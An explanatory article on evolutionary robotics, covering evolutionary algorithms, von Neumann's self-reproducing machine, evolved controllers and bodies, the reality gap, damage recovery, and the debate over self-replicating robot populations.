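# Evolutionary robotics and the dispute over self-reproducing robot populations

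## What it means for a robot to evolve, replicate or reproduce

In evolutionary robotics, engineers design robots through repeated variation and selection. They write a program that generates many candidate designs, tests them, discards the poor ones, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats the process. The candidates can be robot bodies, the programs that control them, or both, and most of the testing takes place in computer simulation.

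Some researchers want to move this process from computers to physical robots, whose offspring would differ from their parents. Others want machines that copy themselves exactly, for instance to build up industry on the Moon from local rock. Critics of either plan fear that such machines could multiply or change until people can no longer stop them. The two sides disagree about how fast physical robots could evolve, where their parts and materials would come from, who or what would do the selecting, and whether limits on reproduction would hold.

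The idea of self-reproducing machines is much older than evolutionary robotics. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, trace it to the late 1600s, and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* already dealt with human control over robots' reproduction. Evolutionary robotics dates from the early 1990s, when groups in Lausanne and at the University of Sussex evolved control systems for real robots.

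### One turn of an evolutionary algorithm

Evolutionary robotics uses a search procedure called an *evolutionary algorithm*. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes new ones by altering or mixing the better ones. Each candidate has a *genotype*, which is the coded description that the algorithm copies and changes. The genotype specifies a *phenotype*, which is the simulated or physical robot that is tested.

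Take a small robot with two wheels and a light sensor on each side of its nose. Its task is to drive to a lamp. Its *controller*, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, consists of two sums:

- left wheel speed = a × left sensor + b × right sensor
- right wheel speed = c × left sensor + d × right sensor

The genotype is the list of four weights (a, b, c, d). The *morphology* is the robot's body, including its shape, parts, joints, sensors and motors. It stays fixed in this example, but in other experiments it evolves too.

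The program starts with an *initial population* of, say, twenty genotypes and sets every weight at random between −1 and 1. Most robots with these weights will spin on the spot or reverse into a wall.

The next stage is the *test*, which the review *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) divides into four steps: translating the genotype into a phenotype, putting the robot in its environment, watching it act for a while, and computing a score from what it did. The rule for computing the score is the *fitness function*. For the lamp robot, it could be how much closer the robot gets to the lamp in twenty seconds, averaged over trials with the lamp to the left and to the right.

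The next step is *selection*. A common method is the tournament, in which the program draws a few candidates at random and makes the best one a parent. Suppose two tournaments yield parents P and Q. The left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.4 when the lamp is on the left, and the readings swap when it is on the right. A robot turns towards the side of its slower wheel.

| Genotype (a, b, c, d) | Lamp to the left: wheel speeds, left / right | Lamp to the right: wheel speeds, left / right |
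|---|---|---|
| P (0.1, 0.9, 0.3, −0.2) | 0.44 / 0.16, turns right | 0.76 / −0.04, turns right |
| Q (−0.3, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1) | −0.16 / 0.68, turns left | 0.04 / 0.40, turns left |
| Child (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.44 / 0.68, turns left | 0.76 / 0.40, turns right |

Wherever the lamp is, P turns right and Q turns left, so each makes progress in about half of its trials. *Recombination* (or crossover) builds a child from pieces of both. This child takes a and b from P and c and d from Q, and it steers towards the lamp from either side. But when the lamp is straight ahead and both sensors read 0.6, its wheels run at 0.60 and 0.54, so it drifts to the right. *Mutation*, a small random change to a weight, might raise c from 0.8 to 0.9, which would make the two speeds equal. Most mutations would not correct the drift, and many would make the robot worse. The next round of tests shows which ones help.

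The last step is *replacement*, in which new candidates take the place of old ones. The program can replace the whole population at once or only a few members at a time, which *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) describes as the steady-state approach. The cycle then repeats until the program has run a fixed number of tests or found a candidate that is good enough.

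Research versions differ from the lamp robot mainly in scale and in what the genotype encodes. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the genotype is a five-by-five grid of cells, each empty or filled with one of several kinds of building block. The filled cells make up the body of a simulated robot. The population holds 100 robots. Tournaments of four determine the parents, and a mutation adds, removes or changes up to three blocks. The 100 offspring replace the entire previous generation because the environment changes over the generations, which makes old scores outdated.

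The lamp robot's designer chose an encoding and a fitness function but did not specify that each sensor should connect to the opposite wheel. The search produced that wiring, in the form of the child's two large weights. The search also depends on chance, so a single success shows only that a result is possible. The 2015 review therefore calls for repeated runs and proper statistics.

### Evolving in simulation and evolving built robots

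Researchers could test the lamp robot in a physics simulator or on a laboratory floor. The same review cites work from 2005 in which real Aibo robot dogs learned to walk by evolutionary methods. But physical trials take time and wear out the hardware, so most projects simulate at least part of the process. These projects then face the *reality gap*, the loss of performance when a design evolved in simulation runs on a physical robot.

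Using real robots does not by itself make evolution physical, though the field's terminology can suggest otherwise. Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) point out in *Evolution of Things* that researchers had used the term "embodied evolution" for systems in which only the controllers evolve. In these systems, a robot's processor holds a set of candidate controllers, tries them one after another in the real world, and breeds new ones from the best. The controllers are created and deleted in software, while the robot's body stays the same.

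In *physical evolution*, the candidate bodies are real machines, so someone or something has to build each one and dispose of it afterwards. Eiben and colleagues describe an advanced form with real birth and death, in which robots reproduce and undergo selection on their own, at their own times, with no central program controlling the process. Selection may depend partly on a task that people set and partly on whether the robots survive and reproduce in their environment.

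That change allows the size of the population to vary. In the lamp example, the program fixed it at twenty. When machines reproduce on their own, their number can rise or fall, and Eiben and colleagues list both extinction and population explosion as problems that designers of such a system would have to solve.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann saw a reason to doubt that a machine could build its own offspring. A machine that makes another machine must hold a complete description of its product, plus the equipment to carry it out. So it ought to be more complicated than what it makes, and each generation of machines ought to be simpler than the last. Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as they are, and over long periods some lineages have grown more so. A second worry is that a machine containing a full description of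 itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution has four components. A *constructor*, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts lying about. A *copier*, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it. A *control unit*, C (no relation of the controller that steers a robot), runs A and B in turn, puts the fresh description into the new machine and sets it free. The fourth component is the description itself, which one can picture as a punched tape. Write d(X) for the description of a machine X, and M for A, B and C joined together. Then:

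1. A, given d(X), builds X.
2. B, given d(X), makes a second d(X).
3. M, given d(X), therefore produces X with its own d(X) on board.
4. Let X be M itself. M, given d(M), produces M with d(M) on board.

The fourth line is self-reproduction. It is not circular, because the definitions of A, B and C hold for any X and do not mention M. It also avoids the endless regress, because B copies the tape as a mere string of marks, so the tape need not contain a description of itself. Sipper (1998), in *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication*, stresses that the tape is used twice, first as instructions and then as material to copy. He notes how closely this resembles the genetic machinery of cells, which biologists worked out in the decade after von Neumann.

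Doubrovinski (2026) explains in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* why neither of the two main units, the constructor and the copier, could reproduce itself alone. A constructor that receives its own description will build a second constructor, but the offspring has no description and so cannot build another. A copier can duplicate any tape, but the tape does not reproduce itself, because the copier does the copying, as a photocopier does with a page.

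The copied tape also makes evolution possible. If an error alters a mark that sets the length of a gripper arm, the constructor reads the altered mark and gives the offspring a longer arm. The copier duplicates the altered mark, so the grandchildren have longer arms too. If the parent bends its arm in an accident, the offspring's arm is still straight because it is built from the tape. Doubrovinski uses this asymmetry to formally define a self-reproducer's code as the part whose changes pass to the offspring, and its machinery as the part whose changes do not, because each generation rebuilds it from the code.

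Von Neumann expected most such errors to be fatal, since a random change in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C will usually produce offspring that cannot reproduce. But the tape can also describe a device that plays no part in reproduction, such as a drill. An error in that part produces a machine that has a different drill but can still reproduce and pass the change on, so selection can act on it.

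A machine could also reproduce without a tape. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) describes a method it calls self-examination, in which a machine inspects its own structure and builds the copy step by step, so no separate complete description exists. If self-copying strands of RNA preceded cellular life, they arguably reproduced this way. The method looks less attractive for robots, because parts that connect in every direction are much harder to trace than marks in a row, and a machine that copied its own body would also copy any damage, such as a bent arm.

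Von Neumann's result is about logic. The only model he worked out in detail before his death in 1957 was a *cellular automaton*, a grid of squares that change state by a fixed rule according to the states of their neighbours. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, one machine with its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, and the first computer implementation, a simplified one, came in 1995. The design did not include fuel, energy or repair. Von Neumann also assumed a supply of ready-made parts within reach, so he did not address *closure*, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can supply without outside help.

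### Replication, reproduction and the four ways to make robots

Von Neumann wanted heritable change because he hoped that his machines would evolve to do harder and harder work. Taylor and Dorin distinguish self-replicators that evolve from those meant for manufacturing. They report, however, that people who work on the manufacturing kind usually see evolution as a danger that the design should prevent, since it could give the machines unplanned abilities.

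Writers use the words for these two aims inconsistently. Sipper calls making an exact duplicate *replication* and keeps *reproduction* for a process with mutation and crossover, which produces variety and eventually evolution. He adds that most authors use the two words interchangeably. Biologists draw the distinction differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) follows Richard Dawkins's usage, in which genes are replicators but organisms are not. Sipper's distinction is more useful for robots, with a small adjustment. *Self-replication* is when a machine makes a copy of itself, and it is *exact* when the machine's designers intend no heritable change. *Self-reproduction* is self-replication with heritable variation, so that selection can act on the offspring. "Exact" thus describes the designers' aim, which a real copying process may not achieve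 over many generations.

Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019) combines this distinction with a second one, between production in one place and production spread across the population, to give a table with four cells. In the version below, the example in the last cell comes from Eiben and colleagues' account of physical evolution.

| | Central production | Distributed production |
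|---|---|---|
| **Identical copies** | A conventional factory with strict quality control | Exact self-replicators, such as Ellery's proposed machine for building lunar infrastructure from lunar materials |
| **Mutated copies** | EvoSphere, Eiben's proposed robot ecosystem, in which a single production centre builds every new robot | Self-reproducers, such as robots that build varied offspring on their own with no central loop |

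Nobody in the dispute objects to the conventional factory, but designs that depart from it in either direction raise concerns. Ellery and Eiben name two dangers of runaway replication: uncontrolled growth in numbers, and uncontrolled, unwanted changes in what the individual machines are and do. Uncontrolled growth is a risk in the right-hand column, where each new robot can also build robots, so one machine becomes two, then four, then eight. Unwanted change is a risk in the bottom row. Self-reproducing robots in the bottom right-hand cell would carry both risks and are the main subject of the dispute. EvoSphere and the lunar replicator are also part of it because each design allows one risk and is meant to prevent the other.

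A system can also move from one cell of the table to another. Ellery and Eiben think some evolutionary divergence is probably inevitable in a growing population of self-replicators, because copying errors eventually get through, so an exact replicator can end up in the cell below. They also reject full centralisation as impractical for the lunar project, because it would give up most of what makes self-replication attractive, which is exponential growth in productive capacity. Anyone who wants that growth therefore has a reason to move from the left-hand column to the right-hand one.

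## Evolving controllers

The lamp robot's controller consisted of four weights. Research controllers are usually *neural networks*, which do the same kind of calculation on a larger scale. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total. In a *recurrent* network, some units also receive outputs from the previous moment, so the robot has a memory, which the lamp robot lacked, and its response depends partly on what has just happened.

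*Evolutionary Robotics* says networks are preferred because they presuppose little. A network can take raw sensor readings and issue low-level motor commands. With enough units it can approximate any function, and with recurrent connections any dynamical system. Floreano and Mondada, in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (1994), add that a small change to a network usually makes a small change in what the robot does, so mutation can improve a half-working controller gradually. A random edit to ordinary program code would more often break the program.

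The genotype can be a list of weights, as it was for the lamp robot. If evolution can also change the number of units, the encoding needs more care, because inserting a unit into a plain list can scramble the rest of the network. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey avoided this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* by using thirty fixed slots, each of which could describe one unit and its connections. Their networks typically filled ten to twelve slots, and a mutation could fill or empty a slot with little effect on the rest of the network.

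### The Khepera experiment

In the early 1990s nearly everyone who evolved neural controllers did so in simulation. Floreano and Mondada evolved theirs entirely on a real robot, with no human intervention once the process had started. Their robot, the Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across with two wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors, six on one side and two on the other. They put it in a ring-shaped corridor of about 80 by 50 cm, with passages 8 to 12 cm wide. A cable linked the robot to a workstation that ran the networks and the evolutionary algorithm.

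Each network had eight inputs, one per sensor, and two output units, one per wheel. The output y of wheel unit j at time t was

y_j(t) = f( Σ w_ij · x_i(t) + Σ r_kj · y_k(t − 1) − θ_j )

Here x_i is the reading of sensor i, w_ij is its weight, r_kj is the weight on an output from the previous step, θ_j is a threshold, and f is an S-shaped curve that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The genotype listed all the weights and thresholds as decimal numbers.

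The fitness function multiplied three terms, each between 0 and 1:

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn. Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, rescaled so that 1 means full speed in opposite directions. i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises as the robot nears a wall. The formula rewards speed, straightness and distance from obstacles. The robot could measure all three on board, so nobody had to watch and score it.

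In an invented example, one robot cruises down the middle of the corridor with a slight swerve, while another drives fast and perfectly straight but close to a wall. Wheel speeds are given as fractions of the 80 mm/s maximum.

| Behaviour | Wheel speeds | V | Δv | i | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising mid-corridor | 0.62 and 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.60 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.36 |
| Racing beside a wall | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 × 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.20 |

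The slower robot wins because the terms are multiplied, so high values in two of them cannot make up for a low third. A robot that spins on the spot at full speed scores zero. The square root increases the penalty for small swerves, so the cruising robot loses 14% of its score for a Δv of only 0.02.

The 80 genotypes in the population took turns controlling a single robot. Each turn lasted 24 seconds, enough for 80 motor actions of 300 milliseconds. The wheels then ran at random speeds for 5 seconds so that the next candidate would not start where the last one had got stuck. At 29 seconds per candidate, this comes to about 39 minutes per generation, or about 65 hours for 100 generations. *Roulette-wheel selection* determined the parents, giving each candidate a chance of being chosen proportional to its rescaled score.

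In the first generations, the best robots moved straight ahead at about 2 mm/s, while most of the others rotated in place. By about generation 50, the best ones drove complete laps without touching the walls. After that only their speed increased, levelling off at 48 mm/s in open stretches even when Floreano and Mondada continued to generation 200. The formula rewards speed, but the sensors and motors updated only every 300 milliseconds. At 80 mm/s, the robot would have covered 24 mm between updates, in a corridor that left it 12 to 32 mm of clearance on each side.

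The Khepera is round and drives equally well in both directions, but in every run the robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front. Those that drove the other way got stuck in corners and left few offspring. The best controllers also worked in new surroundings, in full sunlight, and on other Khepera robots.

The result was modest as engineering. A simple hand-designed controller, the Braitenberg vehicle, already avoided obstacles well, although it stalled when its left and right sensors were equally active. Recurrent connections let the evolved networks get out of this stall. But wall avoidance took 65 hours to evolve, and a behaviour that needed 1,000 generations at the same pace would have taken 27 days of continuous running.

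### The reality gap and its remedies

Simulation removes most of that wait but introduces the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it on a four-legged robot with eight motors, whose gait depended on only two numbers. They evolved the gait in simulation ten times and tested each winner on the real robot. The winners averaged 1,294 mm in ten seconds in simulation and 411 mm on the floor.

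Because only two numbers varied, Mouret and colleagues could also map the whole search space, using 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one had a single important peak, which partly overlapped one of the four. The simulator was inaccurate for slipping feet and for gaits that keep the robot off balance, where small errors grow quickly. Selection makes this problem worse because an evolutionary algorithm keeps any gait that scores well, even one that does so only because the simulator is wrong. An engineer usually knows which parts of a simulation not to trust.

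An early remedy was to add random noise to the simulated sensors and motors. Jakobi and his co-authors tested this on the Khepera robot in 1995. They built a simulator from careful measurements of the robot and evolved controllers for two behaviours, obstacle avoidance and light seeking, under three levels of noise, with five runs for each combination. They then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of ten.

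| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance: average match | Light seeking: average match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the real robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double the measured level | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The experimenters assigned the marks by their own judgement, and five runs per cell is few, but the failures show how some controllers came to depend on the simulator's noise level. One controller evolved without noise circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which no real Khepera can do. A light-seeker evolved under double noise needed the extra noise to move. When it faced the lamp, both of its light sensors read slightly too low to drive the wheels together, and only random noise pushed the readings over the threshold. On the real robot it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the light. Noise helped most when it resembled the real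 robot's noise, but accurate simulators become harder to build as robots become more complicated.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed the *minimal simulation*, which models only the few interactions that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. Everything else in it can be crude or wrong, provided that it changes at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relies on these inaccurate parts will do well in some trials and badly in others, so selection will remove it. The modelled interactions also vary slightly between trials, so that the surviving controllers can tolerate errors in the model. This variation between trials is essential, because controllers can evolve to depend on noise that is present in every trial, as the light-seeker had shown.

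Jakobi tested a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on its left or right, and had to turn towards the lamp's side at the junction, where the lamp was out of sight. The simulator replaced the maze with two straight corridors. It moved the robot down the first, then lifted it out, rotated it and dropped it into the middle of the second. The simulated robot then had a solid wall behind it, where a real maze would have the opening to the first corridor, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall arbitrary. The simulator took about 300 lines of code.

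A good controller usually evolved within about 1,000 generations. Each generation had 300 evaluations, each made up of ten 15-second trials, so the same search on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. The simulation took about four hours on a workstation. Jakobi then ran one evolved network through 60 trials in a real maze, and it turned the correct way in all of them. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 cm.

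The method still depends on a person identifying in advance which interactions matter, which is fairly easy for a wheeled disc in a corridor. If there is too much variation, the search also fails to evolve a reliable controller.

Mouret and colleagues leave more of that judgement to the algorithm. Their simulator was accurate for some gaits and useless for others, so their program learns to estimate how closely each candidate's simulated and real movements would agree. It selects for this estimate, called the *transferability* score, together with distance travelled in simulation. The estimates come from a handful of trials on the real robot. Every 20 generations, the robot runs the candidate that differs most from the rest of the population, and the program compares the real trajectory with the simulated one. It scores an untested gait by averaging the results of the tested ones, giving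 more weight to those that resemble it in distance covered, body height and final heading.

With a population of 40 and 200 generations, this took about ten trials on the real robot. The resulting gaits performed almost equally well in simulation and on the real robot, where they beat those from every other method in the comparison, including a search run directly on the robot with 20 trials. A better gait existed that covered about 1,500 mm on the real robot, but the method avoids regions of the search space that the simulator models badly, even when they contain good gaits.

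The remaining option is to evolve controllers on the robots while they work. In *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) reserve the term *embodied evolution* for groups of at least two robots that exchange genotypes without a central program directing the process. Each robot acts under its current genotype and, where the designers have set a goal, measures its own performance. When another robot comes within range, the two swap genotypes and store what they receive. When a robot's allotted time or virtual energy runs out, it picks parents from its store, mixes and mutates them, and switches to the new controller. Watson, Ficici and Pollack published the founding experiment in 2002, in which eight robots evolved to seek a light.

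Embodied evolution has no reality gap because it doesn't use a simulator. It can also continue after the robots are deployed somewhere that nobody could model beforehand. However, evaluation runs in real time, and poor controllers are tested on real robots. Because the bodies are fixed, a successful genotype can spread to more robots but cannot create new ones. Some versions have no fitness function, but Bredeche and colleagues note that genotypes still compete in how well they spread, and that a robot's behaviour largely determines whether it meets others to pass its genotype on to.

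### MAP-Elites and recovery from damage

*Quality-diversity* algorithms collect many good controllers that work in different ways, whereas the methods described so far look for only one. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) introduced one such algorithm, MAP-Elites, in *Robots that can adapt like animals* and used it to help a damaged six-legged robot walk again.

The user first decides in which respects the controllers should differ. For the six-legged robot these were the fractions of time that each leg spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Six legs with five values each give 15,625 combinations, which one can picture as cells in a large grid. The algorithm then works as follows:

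1. Generate random controllers and simulate each one, recording its walking speed and the cell it belongs to. Keep the fastest in each cell.
2. Pick one of the stored controllers at random, with equal chances for all, and make a mutated copy.
3. Simulate the copy and find its cell, which may not be its parent's.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a slower controller, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
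5. Return to step 2.

Suppose a mutant walks at 0.15 m/s while barely using its middle left leg. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm would probably discard it in favour of gaits twice as fast. MAP-Elites compares it only with the gait currently stored in its own cell, and keeps it if that gait is slower. Keeping different kinds of gait also helps the search, because a good gait of one kind is often a small mutation away from a good gait of another. Searching for all kinds together is therefore much quicker than searching for each separately.

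Cully and colleagues ran the loop 40 million times, which took about two weeks on one multi-core computer. The finished map held about 13,000 gaits and filled more than four-fifths of the grid. Each gait consisted of 36 numbers that set the rhythm of the robot's 18 motors.

All of this happened before any damage. When the real robot later slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed in the map, measures its actual speed and revises the map. The revised prediction for any gait is its simulated speed plus a correction, which the program infers from the errors measured so far and applies most strongly to similar gaits. For example, suppose the predicted speeds are 0.30 m/s for gait A, 0.29 for its neighbour B and 0.25 for a very different gait C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, an error of −0.25. If the program assumes a correlation of 0.8 between A and B, B's prediction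 falls by 0.20 to 0.09. C's hardly changes, so the robot tries C next instead of B. When choosing a gait, the program also gives some preference to those whose speed is still uncertain. The search stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best remaining prediction.

The experiment tested each of eight independently evolved maps five times under each of six conditions, for 240 runs in all. The baseline was a standard hand-designed gait in which the legs move in two groups of three.

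| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After adaptation, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials, and slow cases took a little over two minutes. The robot never diagnosed the damage. The method treats damage such as a lost leg as a sudden widening of the reality gap, the difference between the real robot and the simulated one.

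The one-minute recovery needed both evolution and a separate statistical method, Bayesian optimisation. Evolution built the map over two weeks, and Bayesian optimisation chose the trials. When Cully and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search the 36 numbers directly, without a map, they found no working controller. The robot can recover only if the map already contains a gait that still works after the damage.

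### Evolution beside reinforcement learning

Most of these results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 and 2026 an engineer who wanted a legged robot of fixed design to walk would normally use *reinforcement learning*. Like evolution, it improves a neural network by trial and error, usually in simulation, but it uses more information from each trial. An evolutionary algorithm typically reduces a trial to one score. A 15-second trial with ten updates a second, as in Jakobi's maze, can give a reinforcement-learning program 150 separate rewards. The program uses them to estimate, for every weight in the network, which direction of change would make the better-rewarded actions more likely, whereas mutation changes weights without any such estimate.

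That difference matters little for the sixteen sensor weights of the Khepera network, but it matters a great deal for modern walking controllers, which commonly have hundreds of thousands of weights. Evolution can train networks that large, but it generally needs far more simulated experience. Graphics processors have helped both approaches because they can simulate thousands of robots at once.

Reinforcement learning also faces the reality gap. Its usual remedy, *domain randomisation*, varies friction, body mass, motor strength and other properties between simulated trials so the controller cannot depend on any single value. Jakobi recommended a very similar method in 1997, and the approach has outlasted the small evolved networks he tested it on.

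Evolution needs only a way to rank whole trials, so it keeps an advantage over reinforcement learning where intermediate rewards are hard to define or where a tiny change in the controller makes the score jump. It is also the natural choice when the aim is a collection of different behaviours, as in damage recovery. Researchers often combine the two approaches for this purpose, using MAP-Elites to maintain a map of controllers and reinforcement learning to improve individual controllers within it.

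The case for evolution is clearest when the robot's body can also change. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of a network whose inputs and outputs correspond to particular sensors and motors. It offers no comparably direct way to determine whether the robot should have a fifth leg, whereas mutation can add one and the resulting robot can be tested. Many projects therefore use evolution to generate bodies and a learning algorithm to train a controller for each.

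## Evolving bodies together with controllers

Evolving a robot's body requires a genotype that describes the body and a controller that suits it. The controller has proved the harder problem, because a four-legged walker that loses a leg to a mutation still has a gait for four legs. Much of the recent research concerns what happens to a new body before its controller has adapted to it.

### How a genotype describes a body

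A *direct encoding* lists a robot's parts one by one. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* uses one, a five-by-five grid with one entry per building block. For robots made of larger modules, the list is usually a tree. In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, the tree starts from a head module and records which block or motorised joint attaches to which side of its parent. Each joint's entry also holds the settings for that joint's controller.

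Other encodings store rules for growing a body. An *L-system*, a method that the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer devised to model plant growth, repeatedly replaces symbols with strings of symbols. An invented example has two rules:

- segment → block, left leg, right leg, segment
- leg → joint, rod

Applying the first rule three times produces a row of three blocks with six legs, and the second rule builds each leg. If a mutation changes the second rule to "joint, rod, joint, rod", all six legs gain a knee at once.

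A *compositional pattern-producing network*, or CPPN, is a small neural network that specifies the body's shape. The program gives it the coordinates of a location, and its outputs determine what goes there. The version in Luo, Miras and colleagues' *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023) has four inputs: the three coordinates and the distance from the robot's core. Three of its outputs are scores for a brick, a joint and empty space, and the program picks the option with the highest score. Two more outputs determine whether the part is rotated.

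The units of a CPPN can apply different functions to their inputs, including symmetric and repeating ones. *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines* credits these functions with producing symmetry, repetition, and repetition with variation, all common in animals. Suppose a row has seven positions, numbered −3 to 3, and a network puts a leg at each position x where cos(πx) is positive. Legs appear at −2, 0 and 2. If a mutation changes the weight π to 2π/3, they move to −3, 0 and 3, and the body stays symmetrical. The network can also stay small while the body grows, and *Bio-Inspired Optimization in Soft Robot Design* gives this compactness as a reason CPPNs are widely used in soft robotics.

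All three encodings could describe a robot with six kneed legs, but they differ in how easily evolution gets there. With a direct list, a six-legged robot needs six separate mutations to acquire six knees. Robots with one or two kneed legs come first, and most of them would limp, so selection would probably remove them. With the growth rule, a single mutation adds all six knees, but it can't easily lengthen only the front left leg, which takes one mutation in the direct list. Selection can act only on bodies that mutation has produced, so the encoding strongly influences the search before any robot is tested.

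Even a plain list of modules can bias how bodies evolve. *Generational Replacement and Learning* had to cap its robots at 20 modules because, in early trials, robots that had just gained a module were selected more often and bodies kept growing. The paper suggests this may be because adding a module disrupts a working robot less than other mutations do. It also made the left and right sides of each robot identical, which shrinks the search space but rules out asymmetric bodies.

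### Sims's creatures and the GOLEM robots

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, produced the best-known early results in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994). His genotype was a graph that worked much like a set of growth rules. Each node described a rigid block, its joint and a few local neurons, and each connection specified where to attach the next block. A connection could lead back to its own node, which turned one description into a chain of segments, or it could attach a mirrored copy. Because the neurons were part of the node, copying a limb also copied its control circuit.

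Sims typically used populations of 300, kept the best fifth, and ran 50 to 100 generations. Running 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor parallel computer. Separate runs rewarded swimming, walking, jumping and following a light. Some swimmers paddled with fins and others wriggled like snakes, while the walkers shuffled, rocked or hopped. Tall creatures could earn a walking score by falling over, so Sims let each one collapse into a stable position before he began scoring it.

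In the GOLEM project, reported in *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms* (2000), Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved robots in simulation and then built some of them. The robots were made of bars, ball joints, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons. The initial population was 200 empty machines with no bars or neurons. Mutations added, removed, split and resized parts, and fitness was the distance that a machine's centre of mass travelled in a fixed time. After 300 to 600 generations, Lipson and Pollack chose some of the fittest robots and made their bars and joints on a 3D printer, and a person then snapped in the motors.

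The GOLEM project compared three built machines with their simulated originals. A tetrahedron travelled about 38 cm both in simulation and on the table, after adjustment for the smaller size of the printed version. An arrow-shaped machine travelled about 22 cm where the simulation had predicted 60 cm, and a third travelled about 23 cm where it had predicted 85 cm. The limbs of the last two slipped on the surface, a familiar case of the reality gap. GOLEM automated the design and most of the fabrication, but nobody bred from the printed robots, and their performance on the table had no effect on the next generation.

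### The legged metamachines

The same holds for the most athletic robots from this line of work, the legged metamachines that Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University described in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. A metamachine consists of modules about half a metre long. Each module has two rods that meet at a sphere, which contains one motor, a battery and a small computer. A single module can roll, turn and jump without help.

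The university's announcement and the paper describe the design process differently. According to Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), an evolutionary algorithm bred the bodies by mutating and combining the best performers. The paper by Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, describes another procedure:

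1. Generate 500,000 random bodies of two to five modules.
2. Train a neural network to compress each body's description into eight numbers, and to turn any eight numbers back into a body.
3. Use Bayesian optimisation, the statistical method that picked the trial gaits for the damaged six-legged robot, to propose eight promising numbers.
4. Build the corresponding body in simulation and train a walking controller for it by reinforcement learning.
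5. Feed the score back to the optimiser and return to step 3.

This procedure has no parents, offspring or mutations, so it is an evolutionary algorithm only in a loose sense. Its search space was very large because each module has 18 docking points, which allow two modules to combine in 435 distinct ways and five modules in roughly 100 billion.

| Feature of the robots | What determined it |
|---|---|
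| Design of the module | Human engineers |
| Number and arrangement of modules in the three outdoor robots | Bayesian optimisation, with a human preference for paired legs in the three-module case |
| Starting pose | Random sampling, scored by speed |
| Walking, self-righting and jumping turns | Reinforcement learning, separately for each body |
| Body in the main damage tests | Human engineers |
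| Controller in the main damage tests | A network trained to imitate several specialist controllers |

The three-, four- and five-legged robots crossed gravel, grass, tree roots, sand, mud and uneven bricks outdoors without retraining. When a robot landed upside down, its program switched to the self-righting controller for a fixed period of 1.5 to 5 seconds. Kriegman calls them the first robots to set foot outdoors after evolving inside a computer. The controllers had been trained with heavy domain randomisation, so reinforcement learning deserves much of the credit for the outdoor performance. The search for bodies contributed shapes that a person probably would not have drawn.

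For the damage tests, Yu and colleagues used a hand-designed four-legged robot made of five modules. They trained specialist controllers for the intact body and for bodies that had lost one leg, both hind legs or all four legs. They then trained a single transformer, the type of network behind language models, to reproduce the actions of all the specialists. The transformer receives sensor readings and actions from the last 60 time steps, or about three seconds, and adjusts the robot's movement accordingly. The robot therefore doesn't have to stop and try out gaits, as the six-legged robot did.

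In simulation, the team cut the legs at ten randomly chosen sets of points for each type of amputation and ran every case five times. The new controller travelled further than the original walking controller in most cases. It also usually did so in situations it had not been trained on, such as the loss of two diagonally opposite legs, the loss of three legs, or a dead motor still attached to the body. Videos show physical robots coping with damage, and a severed module can roll away on its own. These are strong results for modular construction and the training method, but they are little evidence of whether searching for bodies produces robots that resist damage, because this robot's body did not come from a search.

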